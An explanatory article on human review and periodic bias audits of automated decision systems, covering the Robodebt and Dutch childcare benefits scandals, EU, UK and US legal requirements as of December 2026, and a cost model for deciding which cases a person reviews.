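# Human review and recurring bias and quality assessments of AI systems in use

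## What are human review and recurring assessment, and why do organisations use both?

Organisations use human review and recurring assessment as safeguards when software makes or shapes decisions about people, such as who gets a job interview, a loan or a welfare payment. In human review, a person examines a case and can change its outcome. In a recurring assessment, the organisation examines the system itself at intervals while it is running, to find errors and unequal results between groups such as women and men. Organisations apply both to modern AI and to software that follows a few fixed rules.

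A hypothetical employer receives 10,000 job applications a year and has bought a tool that scores each one and recommends the highest-scoring ones. Its recruiters read the applications, see the scores and decide whom to interview. The company that built the tool is its *provider*, and the employer, which uses it, is its *deployer*. The provider knows how it built and tested the tool, while the employer knows who applied, whom the recruiters turned away and what the job required.

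### The basic terms

*Automated decisions* are usually defined broadly enough to include the employer's choices, even though a recruiter makes every one of them. The definition is deliberately broad because an organisation could otherwise escape the rules by adding a signature at the end. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* is the official explanation of rules that bind about 97 federal institutions. Under the guide, a decision is fully automated when the system makes it alone. It is partially automated when the system gives an officer information, makes an assessment that influences the officer, or takes one decision in a series that leads to the final one. The rules apply even where an officer makes the final decision, and the listed examples include a tool that filters résumés for the interview stage. The rules do not cover software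 that only applies an age limit of 18 set by regulation, because it replaces nobody's judgment.

*Human review*, often called having a "human in the loop", means that a person examines a case and can change the outcome, either before it takes effect or after a complaint. An *override* is a reviewer's decision to depart from the system's recommendation. Some systems do not allow overrides. In October 2026 Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against federal agencies, criticised an aged-care assessment tool for this reason. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), assessors could not replace the tool's result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate. Those assessors took part in the cases but did not review them in the sense meant here, because they could not change the outcome.

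Recurring assessment includes *bias audits*, which statistically compare a system's results across groups, and *monitoring*, which measures a live system's results between formal assessments. It also includes *impact assessments*, which are broader. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (Johnson and Heidari, 2023) defines an impact assessment as a structured process that helps people understand the implications of a proposed AI system, and reports forms ranging from open-ended questionnaires to graded scorecards. Organisations repeat these checks because of *drift*, which occurs when the applicants, the data or the software change after launch and the first test results stop being a reliable guide.

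| Safeguard | What it looks at | What the employer would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | One case | Is this score right for this applicant? |
| Bias audit | The pattern over many cases, by group | Does the tool recommend women as often as men? |
| Monitoring | Live results between formal assessments | Has the share of recommended applicants moved since spring? |
| Impact assessment | The whole use of the system | Whom could scoring harm, and should we score applicants at all? |

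The last row concerns how a system is used more than the software inside it, and a small classroom exercise illustrates the difference. Johnson and Heidari asked 38 students, in teams, to complete impact assessments for an imagined AI model that could hold realistic video conversations. Half the teams learned that the product would conduct first interviews with job candidates, and the other half learned that users would choose its purpose. The model's capabilities were the same in both cases, yet the students with the hiring product more often named fairness as the most urgent concern, while the others leaned towards safety or human autonomy. The exercise is weak evidence because the class was small and the researchers ran no significance tests.

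### Where recurring assessment comes from

Impact assessments come from environmental policy. Since 1970 US federal agencies have had to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them, and other countries adopted similar procedures. Privacy impact assessments later applied the method to personal data, and AI impact assessments borrow from both. Bias audits come from American employment law. In the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, adopted in 1978, four US federal agencies told employers to compare the rates at which people of different races, sexes and ethnic groups passed hiring tests and other selection methods. A rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as a sign of *adverse impact*, and auditors of AI hiring tools still calculate this ratio, now called the impact ratio. An environmental assessment takes place before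 a project is built, so it relies on prediction, while a test for adverse impact needs results from people who have already gone through the selection.

### Why neither replaces the other

Suppose that half of the employer's 10,000 applicants in a year are women, and that the tool recommends 30% of the men and 21% of the women, or 1,500 men and 1,050 women. A recruiter who reads 40 applications a day, 20 from each sex, will see on average six recommended men and about four recommended women. These numbers are so small that, by chance, the recruiter will see at least as many recommended women as men on roughly one day in three. No single file looks wrong, and even a careful recruiter could work for weeks without suspecting anything. Many recruiters are less careful because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output without enough checking. An auditor with the whole year's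 results can easily see the gap of 450 recommendations, which is about ten times the standard deviation expected from chance alone. The gap doesn't establish that the tool is unfair, but it gives the auditor a reason to investigate.

The auditor's figures are of little use to an individual applicant. Of the 5,000 women, 3,950 were not recommended, and the comparison doesn't show which 450 of them would have been recommended at the men's rate. Repairing the tool would help next year's applicants without changing this year's rejections. An audit that compares men and women also misses errors that affect both equally often, such as misread foreign diplomas. An applicant whose diploma was misread needs a person who will open her file and has the authority to reinstate her.

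### Robodebt: checks removed, and warnings that changed nothing

Official investigators have documented two large government failures that show these gaps. The first is Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used software to claim back supposed overpayments of welfare benefits from July 2015 to November 2019. The lawyer Raymond Sun remarked in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* that it was not technically an AI system. The software did little more than division and comparison.

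The responsible department had compared people's declared income with tax records since 1991. *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*, a July 2017 paper by Commonwealth Ombudsman staff (Meers, Durvasula and colleagues), describes the older process, in which a compliance officer handled every mismatch. The officer asked the person for payslips and, if none came, generally used legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. The officer could take the annual income from the tax office and spread it evenly over the period only when every other means had failed. Officers could manage about 20,000 such investigations a year. The online system that replaced this process in July 2016 sent out about 20,000 letters a week. People had to find their own pay records, some of them for work six financial years back, and the system used the average if no figures arrived.

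Averaging fails because Australian benefits depend on income in each fortnight. A person might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. The tax office holds only the annual figure, A$26,000. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that is A$1,000 a fortnight, including the 13 in which the person earned nothing. The software treats that A$1,000 as undeclared income in each of those 13 fortnights and calculates a debt. An officer with the payslips would have seen the mistake.

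According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against approximately 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. In June 2026 the court approved a further A$475 million in compensation. A royal commission, Australia's highest form of public inquiry, reported in 2023 that the scheme's online phase involved "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts". *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023) puts this passage at the centre of its account.

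Some people in the Robodebt scheme did get human review after their debts were raised, but this did not stop the scheme. The tribunal that heard welfare appeals rejected income averaging in numerous decisions, as the Federal Court noted, but the government kept using it. A ruling of that kind can cancel one person's debt while the same calculation goes on producing others. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) therefore recommended that the agency set up a system to identify tribunal cases with wider significance and bring them to senior officials.

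Assessment failed too. The Ombudsman's office investigated the system in early 2017 and criticised its letters, usability and fairness. But Meers and colleagues reported that the office was satisfied the debts were accurate, given the information the department held at the time. The software had done the averaging correctly, but averaging was the wrong method, and the courts later rejected it as a basis for debts. Murray and colleagues, citing the commission's report, write that one department had failed to adequately disclose information about the scheme to the investigators. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023), there were 220,439 reviews of welfare recipients before 2017 and about 929,000 from then on. An assessment that rejected averaging in early 2017 could have come before four-fifths of these reviews.

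The commission recommended both that people affected by automated decisions should have a clear path to review and that a public body should have the power to monitor and audit the systems for technical soundness, fairness, bias and usability.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: reviewers who could not see why

The benefits office of the Dutch tax authority, which paid childcare benefits to some 583,000 households, still had staff review applications after it began using a risk model in 2013. The model was trained on examples of correct and incorrect applications. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, an investigation report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), describes how it worked. Each month the model compared applications on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and nursery, and gave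 each a risk score from 0 to 1. Staff manually checked the 100 applications with the highest scores. A high score could delay payment and lead to a demand for documents.

One of the indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The authority found that the office did not need it, because less intrusive data would have been enough, and that the distinction had no objective justification. It judged the practice unlawful and discriminatory. In November 2021, it fined the finance minister €2.75 million over the office's handling of nationality data (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021).

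This was nominally human review, since an employee examined each selected application before the office released the payment. But the employee could not see which indicators had produced the score. Such a reviewer receives a file that is already under suspicion, with no stated reason to test, and never sees the unselected files that would allow a comparison. Some of these limits came from the system's design. The employee could not have worked out selection rates from single files, but a screen that listed "not Dutch" among the reasons would have shown the problem in the first case. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the tax authorities also consistently refused to clarify their decisions to parents who asked, so parents could not contest what they had supposedly done wrong.

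The office repeatedly tested how well its model predicted incorrect applications, but not whether it treated groups differently. When it retrained the model on new cases in 2018, it found that nationality no longer helped to predict incorrect applications, and it removed the indicator that October. The same test had favoured keeping nationality as long as it had any predictive value, and the indicator stayed in the model for at least two and a half years. A comparison between groups would have revealed the problem much sooner. Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, has published odds ratios of 8.39 for 2014 and 5.74 for 2018 for the risk model's selection of people of foreign descent. Odds ratios exaggerate the difference in selection rates when selection is common. If the model had selected 1% of the other recipients, a ratio of 5.74 would mean that it selected about 5.5% of those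 of foreign descent. People of foreign descent are also a wider group than people without Dutch nationality, so the figures measure the whole pattern of selection and not the effect of the nationality indicator alone.

The model was only part of the scandal. The data protection authority also found that staff, working outside the model, had unlawfully used nationality to search for organised fraud. Tens of thousands of parents and caregivers were falsely accused of fraud, and the affair brought down the Dutch government in 2021. Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024) reported that the same authority warned in its annual report for 2023 that government agencies still widely used discriminatory algorithms and that "very little has changed".

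## What does the law require of organisations that use these systems?

Legislators have used human review in two ways. Some laws cover only decisions in which no person takes a meaningful part, so an organisation can avoid them by adding a genuine reviewer. Others cover any system that influences a decision and require the organisation to provide a reviewer. The European Union has laws of both types. In the United States, California chose the narrower scope and Colorado the wider one. Legal requirements for recurring assessment are weaker. In December 2026, several enacted duties had not yet taken effect, and Colorado had repealed an annual assessment duty before it applied.

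### The GDPR: when is a decision "solely" automated?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

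The employer with 10,000 applications may still fall under Article 22, even though a recruiter reads every file. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities revised in 2018, human review counts only if the reviewer considers all the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the decision. An employee who routinely applies the software's result does not meet this standard.

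In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it even harder for organisations to avoid the rules on automated decisions, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, SCHUFA would owe the applicant no explanation because it had made no decision, and the lender could not give one because it had not calculated the score.

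After SCHUFA, it matters how heavily a decision relies on the score, as well as who signs it. If the employer's recruiters reject nearly everyone with a low score, a rejected applicant can argue that the scoring was the real decision. The court didn't specify how strongly a decision must draw on a score, and it is still unclear how far the ruling applies beyond credit scores. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to make it clearer when organisations may automate decisions.

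Article 35 of the GDPR also requires an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment before it starts to evaluate people systematically by automated means and make significant decisions on that basis. The organisation must review the assessment when the risk changes, but the regulation sets no interval for reviews.

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but later loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on these decisions took effect in February 2026, lets organisations take significant decisions by software alone in many more circumstances, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. Organisations must still give people information about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The act defines a decision as solely automated if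 there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and an organisation judging this must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the result.

### The EU AI Act: human oversight as a duty

The AI Act classifies systems by purpose. Systems meant for certain listed uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits, are *high-risk*. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software as an example. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems have separate duties, set out in the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

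Article 14 mainly concerns providers. They must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The people who do so must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case;
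- interrupt the system.

The Australian aged-care tool would not meet the override requirement, because assessors could not replace its result. The Dutch benefits staff could open the files, but they saw a risk score without the reasons for it, so they could hardly have interpreted it correctly.

Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. The employer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must tell applicants that it uses the system on them, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. It must also monitor the system, and if it has reason to think that the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

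Neither article requires a person to examine every case. The Act requires people who *can* override the tool, but lets the deployer decide how to organise their work. It is stricter only about remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. An employer could therefore meet the wording of Article 26 with a small trained team that watches the tool and steps in when something looks wrong. Article 22 of the GDPR governs whether that employer may send out rejections without individual review.

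The assessment duties are also loosely defined. A deployer must monitor the system on the basis of the provider's instructions, but Article 26 sets no interval and does not mention comparing women with men. The separate fundamental rights impact assessment applies to public bodies and a few kinds of private deployer, but not to ordinary private employers. Article 86 adds a right to an explanation of the system's role in a harmful decision and of the decision's main elements.

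### A postponement, and a draft on who is covered

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to Cooley, the regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original start date.

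The preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026. Businesses also lobbied for the delay. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (2026) reports that more than 110 EU-based companies were among those asking for a two-year pause.

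For systems already in use, the wait could be much longer. The high-risk rules will cover a system that was on the market before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If the employer bought its tool in 2026 and the provider never redesigns it, the high-risk duties may never apply to it. Much will depend on whether regulators count retraining a model as a design change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they are not redesigned, so a welfare agency could run an older risk model until then. The Act's right to an explanation was not postponed, but it covers only high-risk systems. The rules that define those systems do not yet apply, so probably no one can use the right before December 2027.

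The amending regulation also made it easier to test for ethnic bias. To compare ethnic groups, an auditor needs to know applicants' ethnicity, which the GDPR normally forbids organisations to process. The original Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems. The new text extends it to deployers, and to providers of other AI systems, where the processing is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The exception does not oblige the employer to run the test. The same regulation replaced the duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a weaker duty to support their learning.

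According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, an organisation cannot avoid the high-risk class by promising that a person will take the final decision. The Commission reasons that classification depends on a system's purpose, which a human reviewer does not change. A provider can claim an exemption for a system that performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, or improves work that a person has already finished, and the reviewer's role can help to prove this. But a system that profiles people cannot be exempt, and scoring applicants on their suitability for a job is profiling. The draft also treats linked components as one system if together they influence the decision, so a provider cannot avoid the high-risk class by splitting a scoring tool into modules that seem harmless separately.

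SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission's draft has no formal timetable for adoption and that even a final version would not be binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act with binding effect. Still, the Commission's reading fits the Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems. That requirement would make little sense if oversight also took a system out of the high-risk class.

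### Colorado exchanges assessment for individual rights

According to Holland & Knight (2026), Colorado's AI Act of May 2024 was the first in the United States to place wide-ranging duties on both the companies that build high-risk AI and those that use it (deployers). It required both to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, including unequal results that nobody intended. Deployers had to run a risk management programme, complete an impact assessment every year and after any major modification, and tell the state's attorney general if they discovered discrimination. They also had to explain decisions that went against a person and offer a chance to appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Some small deployers had lighter rules.

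Colorado's original act never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations, noting that it regulated the results of AI use regardless of intent, and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect. In 2025 they postponed the start from February to June 2026. That December, President Donald Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, citing Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination as one that might force AI models to produce false results. National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026) describes two years of delays and failed amendments, followed by a federal lawsuit. Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. One of its lead sponsors, Senator Robert Rodriguez, had also sponsored the original.

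The new act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers decisions made on or after 1 January 2027 in employment, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services, with exceptions for some insurers and health-care organisations. It applies when software "materially influences" a decision, which means that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. The act covers the employer's tool even though recruiters make the decisions.

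The employer will have to give notice before it uses the tool, which it can do with a prominent public statement. Within 30 days of rejecting an applicant, it must describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language. It must also tell the applicant how to find out which tool and what kinds of personal data were used. The applicant can then have factual errors corrected, but not opinions, predictions or scores. They can also request "meaningful human review" to the extent "commercially reasonable".

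That last condition could matter a great deal to employers with many applicants. The tool does not recommend 7,450 of the 10,000 applicants. If the employer rejects all 7,450 and one in ten asks for a review, it faces 745 reviews. At half an hour each, they would take about 370 hours, or more than nine weeks of one recruiter's time. The act does not settle whether an employer may refuse such a workload as commercially unreasonable, but it directs the attorney general to adopt clarifying rules by 1 January 2027.

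Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, calls the old duties burdensome, which has been the main argument for replacing them. The 2024 act would have required a deployer to maintain a full compliance programme even if its system had harmed nobody, whereas the new act sets specific tasks with fixed deadlines. Supporters can also point out that discrimination by software remains illegal. The new act confirms that developers and deployers are liable under the state's existing discrimination laws and divides the fault between them. It also voids contract clauses that would make one party pay for the other's discriminatory acts. An employer therefore cannot rely on its provider to cover all the costs, and has a financial reason to test the tool.

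The objection is that the legislature kept individual review but dropped the safeguard that can detect patterns. A rejected woman can have her file reviewed, but the new act does not require anyone to compare the tool's recommendation rates for men (30%) and women (21%). Enforcement also looks limited. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and must normally give the organisation 60 days to correct a violation before acting. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work needs two-fifths of one full-time post.

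The objection is strong, but it depends on whether the annual assessments would have been good. Deployers would have assessed their own systems or hired someone to do it, and no one knows how many would have found a gap like this or acted on it.

### California and New York State

California's privacy agency completed its rules on automated decision technology in September 2025. From 1 January 2027, the rules require larger businesses that use it for significant decisions, including hiring, to notify people beforehand, to explain on request how the technology worked in their case and, with exceptions, to let them opt out. One exception covers businesses that let people appeal to a human reviewer with the power to overturn the decision. Another covers hiring tools that only assess an applicant's ability to do the job, provided the tools work for that purpose and do not unlawfully discriminate.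 An employer that relies on the hiring exception would be wise to have test results showing that its tool meets both conditions.

Unlike the duties in Colorado's act, these duties apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They do not apply to a business with a properly involved reviewer. The rules also require businesses to complete a risk assessment for such uses, review it at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change. For uses that began before 2026, businesses have until the end of 2027 to finish the first assessment.

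Separate Californian employment rules, in force since October 2025, apply discrimination law to automated hiring tools whether or not a person is involved. They make the quality and results of any bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant evidence in a discrimination case, but do not require employers to test. New York City's Local Law 144 goes further by requiring a yearly bias audit of certain hiring tools.

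New York State's LOADinG Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2024, barred state agencies from using automated systems in decisions about benefits and rights without continuing human review. Agencies also had to assess each system's impact at least every two years and stop using it if they found discriminatory results. Amendments signed in February 2025 rewrote much of the act. They focus on the disclosure of automated employment tools and an inventory of the state's AI systems, so the 2024 text does not reliably show what agencies must do now.

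### US federal policy

Federal agencies have followed memorandum M-25-21 from the White House budget office since April 2025. It covers *high-impact* AI, which means systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Agencies had a year to put minimum practices in place for these systems. They must test a system before launch, write an impact assessment and keep it up to date, monitor the live system, train its operators and ensure human oversight. People harmed by a decision should have access to timely human review and an appeal where appropriate. An agency that cannot comply must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. The memorandum does not bind private employers. Because it is an executive instruction, a later administration can withdraw it, just as this administration replaced the previous one's memorandum.

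The same administration has turned against *disparate impact*, the legal doctrine behind most bias audits. Under this doctrine, a hiring test can be unlawful if it excludes one group more than another without sufficient justification, even if nobody intended this. In April 2025 an executive order directed federal agencies to give such cases low priority and to eliminate the doctrine's use as far as possible. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal employment discrimination law, then decided to close its pending disparate-impact complaints by the end of September 2025. In December the Justice Department removed the doctrine from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

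But the order cannot repeal a statute, and Congress wrote disparate impact into federal employment law in 1991, so rejected applicants can still sue. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed an age-discrimination case against Workday, a provider of hiring software, to proceed as a nationwide collective action. For the employer, the legal risk has moved from the federal regulator to private plaintiffs and the states, and its lawyers would still want to know about a gap between 30% and 21%.

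### When is human involvement real?

Where a law gives human involvement legal effect, someone has to distinguish actual review from just clicking "approve". Definitions of review largely agree on three points but differ in how strict they are.

**Authority.** The European guidelines, California's rules and Colorado's new act all require a reviewer who can change the decision, so a job title is not enough if the software blocks changes. The AI Act requires deployers to give overseers the authority they need.

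California requires the reviewer to know how to interpret and use the output. Colorado more specifically requires the reviewer to have training and enough information to understand the tool's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of data it takes in and the principal factors behind the output, though the provider does not have to reveal trade secrets. A recruiter who sees a score of 62 and knows that the scale runs to 100, but doesn't know the main reasons for the score, might satisfy California's wording but would not satisfy Colorado's.

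A reviewer who looks only at the score has little basis for disagreeing with it. California therefore requires reviewers to analyse the output together with any other relevant information, and Colorado requires them to consider the available primary evidence, which in hiring would presumably include the application. Article 14 of the AI Act contains no such requirement.

Colorado also requires that the reviewer "not default to the system output". This condition addresses automation bias most directly, but it is the hardest to prove. Organisations can document a reviewer's authority and training, but they can judge whether a recruiter defaults to the tool only over many decisions. Even then, few overrides could mean either a passive recruiter or a good tool. None of these four laws and guidelines sets a minimum time per case or an expected rate of overrides.

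The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Law | Human review duty | Assessment duty | How often | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR | On request, for most permitted solely automated decisions | Data protection impact assessment | Before use; again when the risk changes | Since 2018 |
| UK act of 2025 | On request, for significant solely automated decisions | As in the GDPR, under existing UK law | As in the GDPR | Since February 2026 |
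| EU AI Act | Trained overseers who can override | Monitoring; rights assessment for some deployers | No fixed interval | 2 December 2027 (listed uses); 2 August 2028 (products) |
| Colorado, 2024 act | Appeal, with human review where feasible | Impact assessment | Yearly and after major changes | Never |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | On request, where commercially reasonable | None | Not applicable | 1 January 2027 |
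| California privacy rules | Appeal to a person, as one alternative to an opt-out | Risk assessment | At least every three years and after material changes | 2026 (assessments); 1 January 2027 (decisions) |
| New York State, as signed in 2024 | Continuing review | Impact assessment | Every two years | Recast in February 2025 |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Oversight; review and appeal where appropriate | Impact assessment and monitoring | Before use, then periodically | Since April 2025; minimum practices due April 2026 |

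## Where does a person enter an automated decision, and with what power?

A person can review an automated decision before it takes effect or after someone complains, or monitor results across thousands of decisions. In hiring, for example, a recruiter may have the power to change one applicant's outcome but not to correct the software, while the manager who can switch it off may never read an application.

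### One application, from input to correction

An engineer with a foreign degree applies to the employer with 10,000 applications a year. The tool reads her CV and diploma but misclassifies the diploma as a school certificate. Her score is 41 out of 100, below the employer's cut-off of 50, so the tool recommends rejection. A routing rule then determines whether a person looks at the application before the employer rejects her. Nobody opens her file if the rule selects only scores between 45 and 55, but a recruiter does if it also selects applications with documents that the software had trouble reading.

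If the recruiter's screen shows the diploma next to the words "highest qualification: secondary school", she can spot the mistake in seconds. She overrides the recommendation, invites the engineer to an interview and records the reason.

The log should contain the data the tool used, the software version, the score and its main factors, and the recruiter's decision and her reason. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe such a record as a chain that runs from the source data to the effect of the decision. They also distinguish prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. Here the score is the prediction, the advice to reject is the recommendation, the recruiter's choice is the decision, and the email to the engineer is the execution. If the employer logs only the outcome, it can't tell later whether the software or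 the recruiter made a mistake.

A recruiter's override corrects the decision on one application. If someone sorts the year's overrides by reason and finds that the software misread 30 diplomas, the employer can ask the provider to fix the software and can search the log for other applicants rejected because of the same error. Both steps require authority over the system, which recruiters usually lack.

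Canada's immigration department (IRCC) uses a similar process for visitor visas. According to IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), software sorts applications by complexity and can determine without an officer that a simple one meets the eligibility requirements. An officer then checks for security risks and criminal records. Officers assess complex applications in full and make every final decision. The software cannot refuse an application or recommend refusal. IRCC also sends a percentage of the automatic eligibility findings to full human review to check that the software works as intended.

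Officially, only a person can refuse a visa applicant, but the way software sorts applications can influence the officer's decision. In New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, the immigration lawyer Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed argues that officers are more likely to look for reasons to refuse a file when it arrives marked as high-risk. She cites internal figures suggesting that officers spend less than two minutes on each application. Another lawyer, Yameena Ansari, says that applicants have no formal way to challenge how the software sorted them.

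### Five designs

The table compares five ways of involving a person. The hours are for the employer's 10,000 applications, at 12 minutes for an ordinary review and 30 minutes for one an applicant requests.

| Design | What it can catch | What it tends to miss | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of every case | Visible mistakes in any application | Gaps between groups; mistakes that tired reviewers overlook | 2,000 hours |
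| Review of uncertain cases | Mistakes where the software is unsure | Mistakes the software makes with high confidence | 300 hours for 1,500 cases |
| Random sampling | The overall error rate, including confident mistakes | Most individual mistakes | 40 hours for 200 cases |
| Review on request | Mistakes that applicants notice and contest | Mistakes that applicants cannot see | About 370 hours for 745 requests |
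| Supervision of the whole system | Failures that affect many people | Isolated mistakes | Staff time that grows little with the number of cases |

German tax law has allowed a form of selective review since 2017. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation*, the authorities may process tax returns fully automatically, but an official must check those that a risk management system flags for signs of tax evasion. This protects public revenue, but it doesn't necessarily help a taxpayer whose honest return the software has processed wrongly. The Dutch benefits model had the same limitation, because it selected applications that were likely to be incorrect. To protect applicants, an organisation has to select cases by how likely the software is to be wrong.

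Review on request relies on affected people to find mistakes. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, users can contest an online platform's decision to remove a post or suspend an account. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users had contested 165 million such decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and that the platforms reversed 30% of them. Because people mainly contest decisions they think are mistaken, that 30% is not the error rate for all moderation decisions. Users know what they posted and can judge whether it broke a rule, but the engineer has no idea that the tool misread her diploma unless the employer tells her. By the time she complains, someone else may have the job.

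A supervisor of the whole system watches its overall results. The employer's tool normally recommends about 25% of applicants. If that share drops to 15% the day after a software update, a supervisor with the power to stop the tool can pause it at once, a power the tribunals in the Robodebt case did not have over that system.

Most organisations need a mix of these designs. Canada's federal rules require more human involvement in decisions with greater impact, but an organisation that can't review everything still has to choose which cases a person should read.

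### When does a review pay?

A simple rule compares the cost of a review with the cost of the errors it prevents. It uses four quantities:

- *q* is the chance that the system's recommendation is wrong in this case.
- *h* is the chance that the decision is wrong after a person has reviewed it.
- *r* is the cost of one review.
- *c* is the cost of one wrong decision.

Without a review, the expected cost of the case is *q* × *c*. With a review, the organisation pays *r* and still has an expected error cost of *h* × *c*. Review is cheaper when *r* + *hc* < *qc*. Dividing by *c* gives the routing rule:

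*q* > *h* + *r*/*c*

If a 12-minute review costs the employer $12, a wrong decision costs $300 and recruiters are wrong in 6% of the cases they review, the threshold for review is 0.06 + 12/300 = 0.10. The employer should review an application if the tool has more than a 10% chance of getting it wrong. If 15% of the 10,000 applications exceed this threshold, recruiters must review 1,500, which takes 300 hours and costs $18,000.

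Suppose the tool is wrong on average in 20% of those 1,500 applications and in 4% of the other 8,500.

| Policy | Wrong decisions | Cost of errors | Cost of review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 640 | $192,000 | $0 | $192,000 |
| Review 1,500 uncertain cases | 430 | $129,000 | $18,000 | $147,000 |
| Review all 10,000 | 600 | $180,000 | $120,000 | $300,000 |

Reviewing every case causes 170 more errors than reviewing only the uncertain ones, because the recruiters are wrong more often than the tool on easy cases. That result depends on the assumption that recruiters do equally well on easy and hard cases. If they were wrong in only 2% of the easy cases, reviewing those cases would prevent 170 errors. But the review would cost $102,000 and save $51,000, so it would be worth the money only if each error cost more than $600.

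The answer also depends on whose losses count. The $300 might cover the employer's loss when it interviews an unsuitable person or misses a good one, but the engineer loses the chance of a job, which could be worth far more to her. If the employer raised *c* to $3,000 to include such losses, the threshold would fall to 0.064. The threshold never falls below *h*, however high the cost of an error, because a review can't improve decisions on which the reviewer is wrong more often than the software.

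Some reasons for review aren't in the formula. People may value a hearing even when it doesn't change the result. The law may also require one, as the GDPR can for rejections among the 8,500 unread applications.

### Where the rule fails

The rule works only if *q* is well calibrated, meaning that when the software gives a 10% chance of error, it is wrong in about 10% of cases. If it mistakes the engineer's diploma for a school certificate but gives her a low *q*, no one reads her file.

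In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) measured a similar problem in a language model that classified software tools by what they could do, such as delete files or spend money. In a simulation where a user had banned one category, the model failed to stop 14% of the tools in that category. Sending its low-confidence answers to a person cut this only to 11%, because the model had been confident about most of its mistakes. This review also raised the share of permitted tools that the system interrupted from 4% to 7%.

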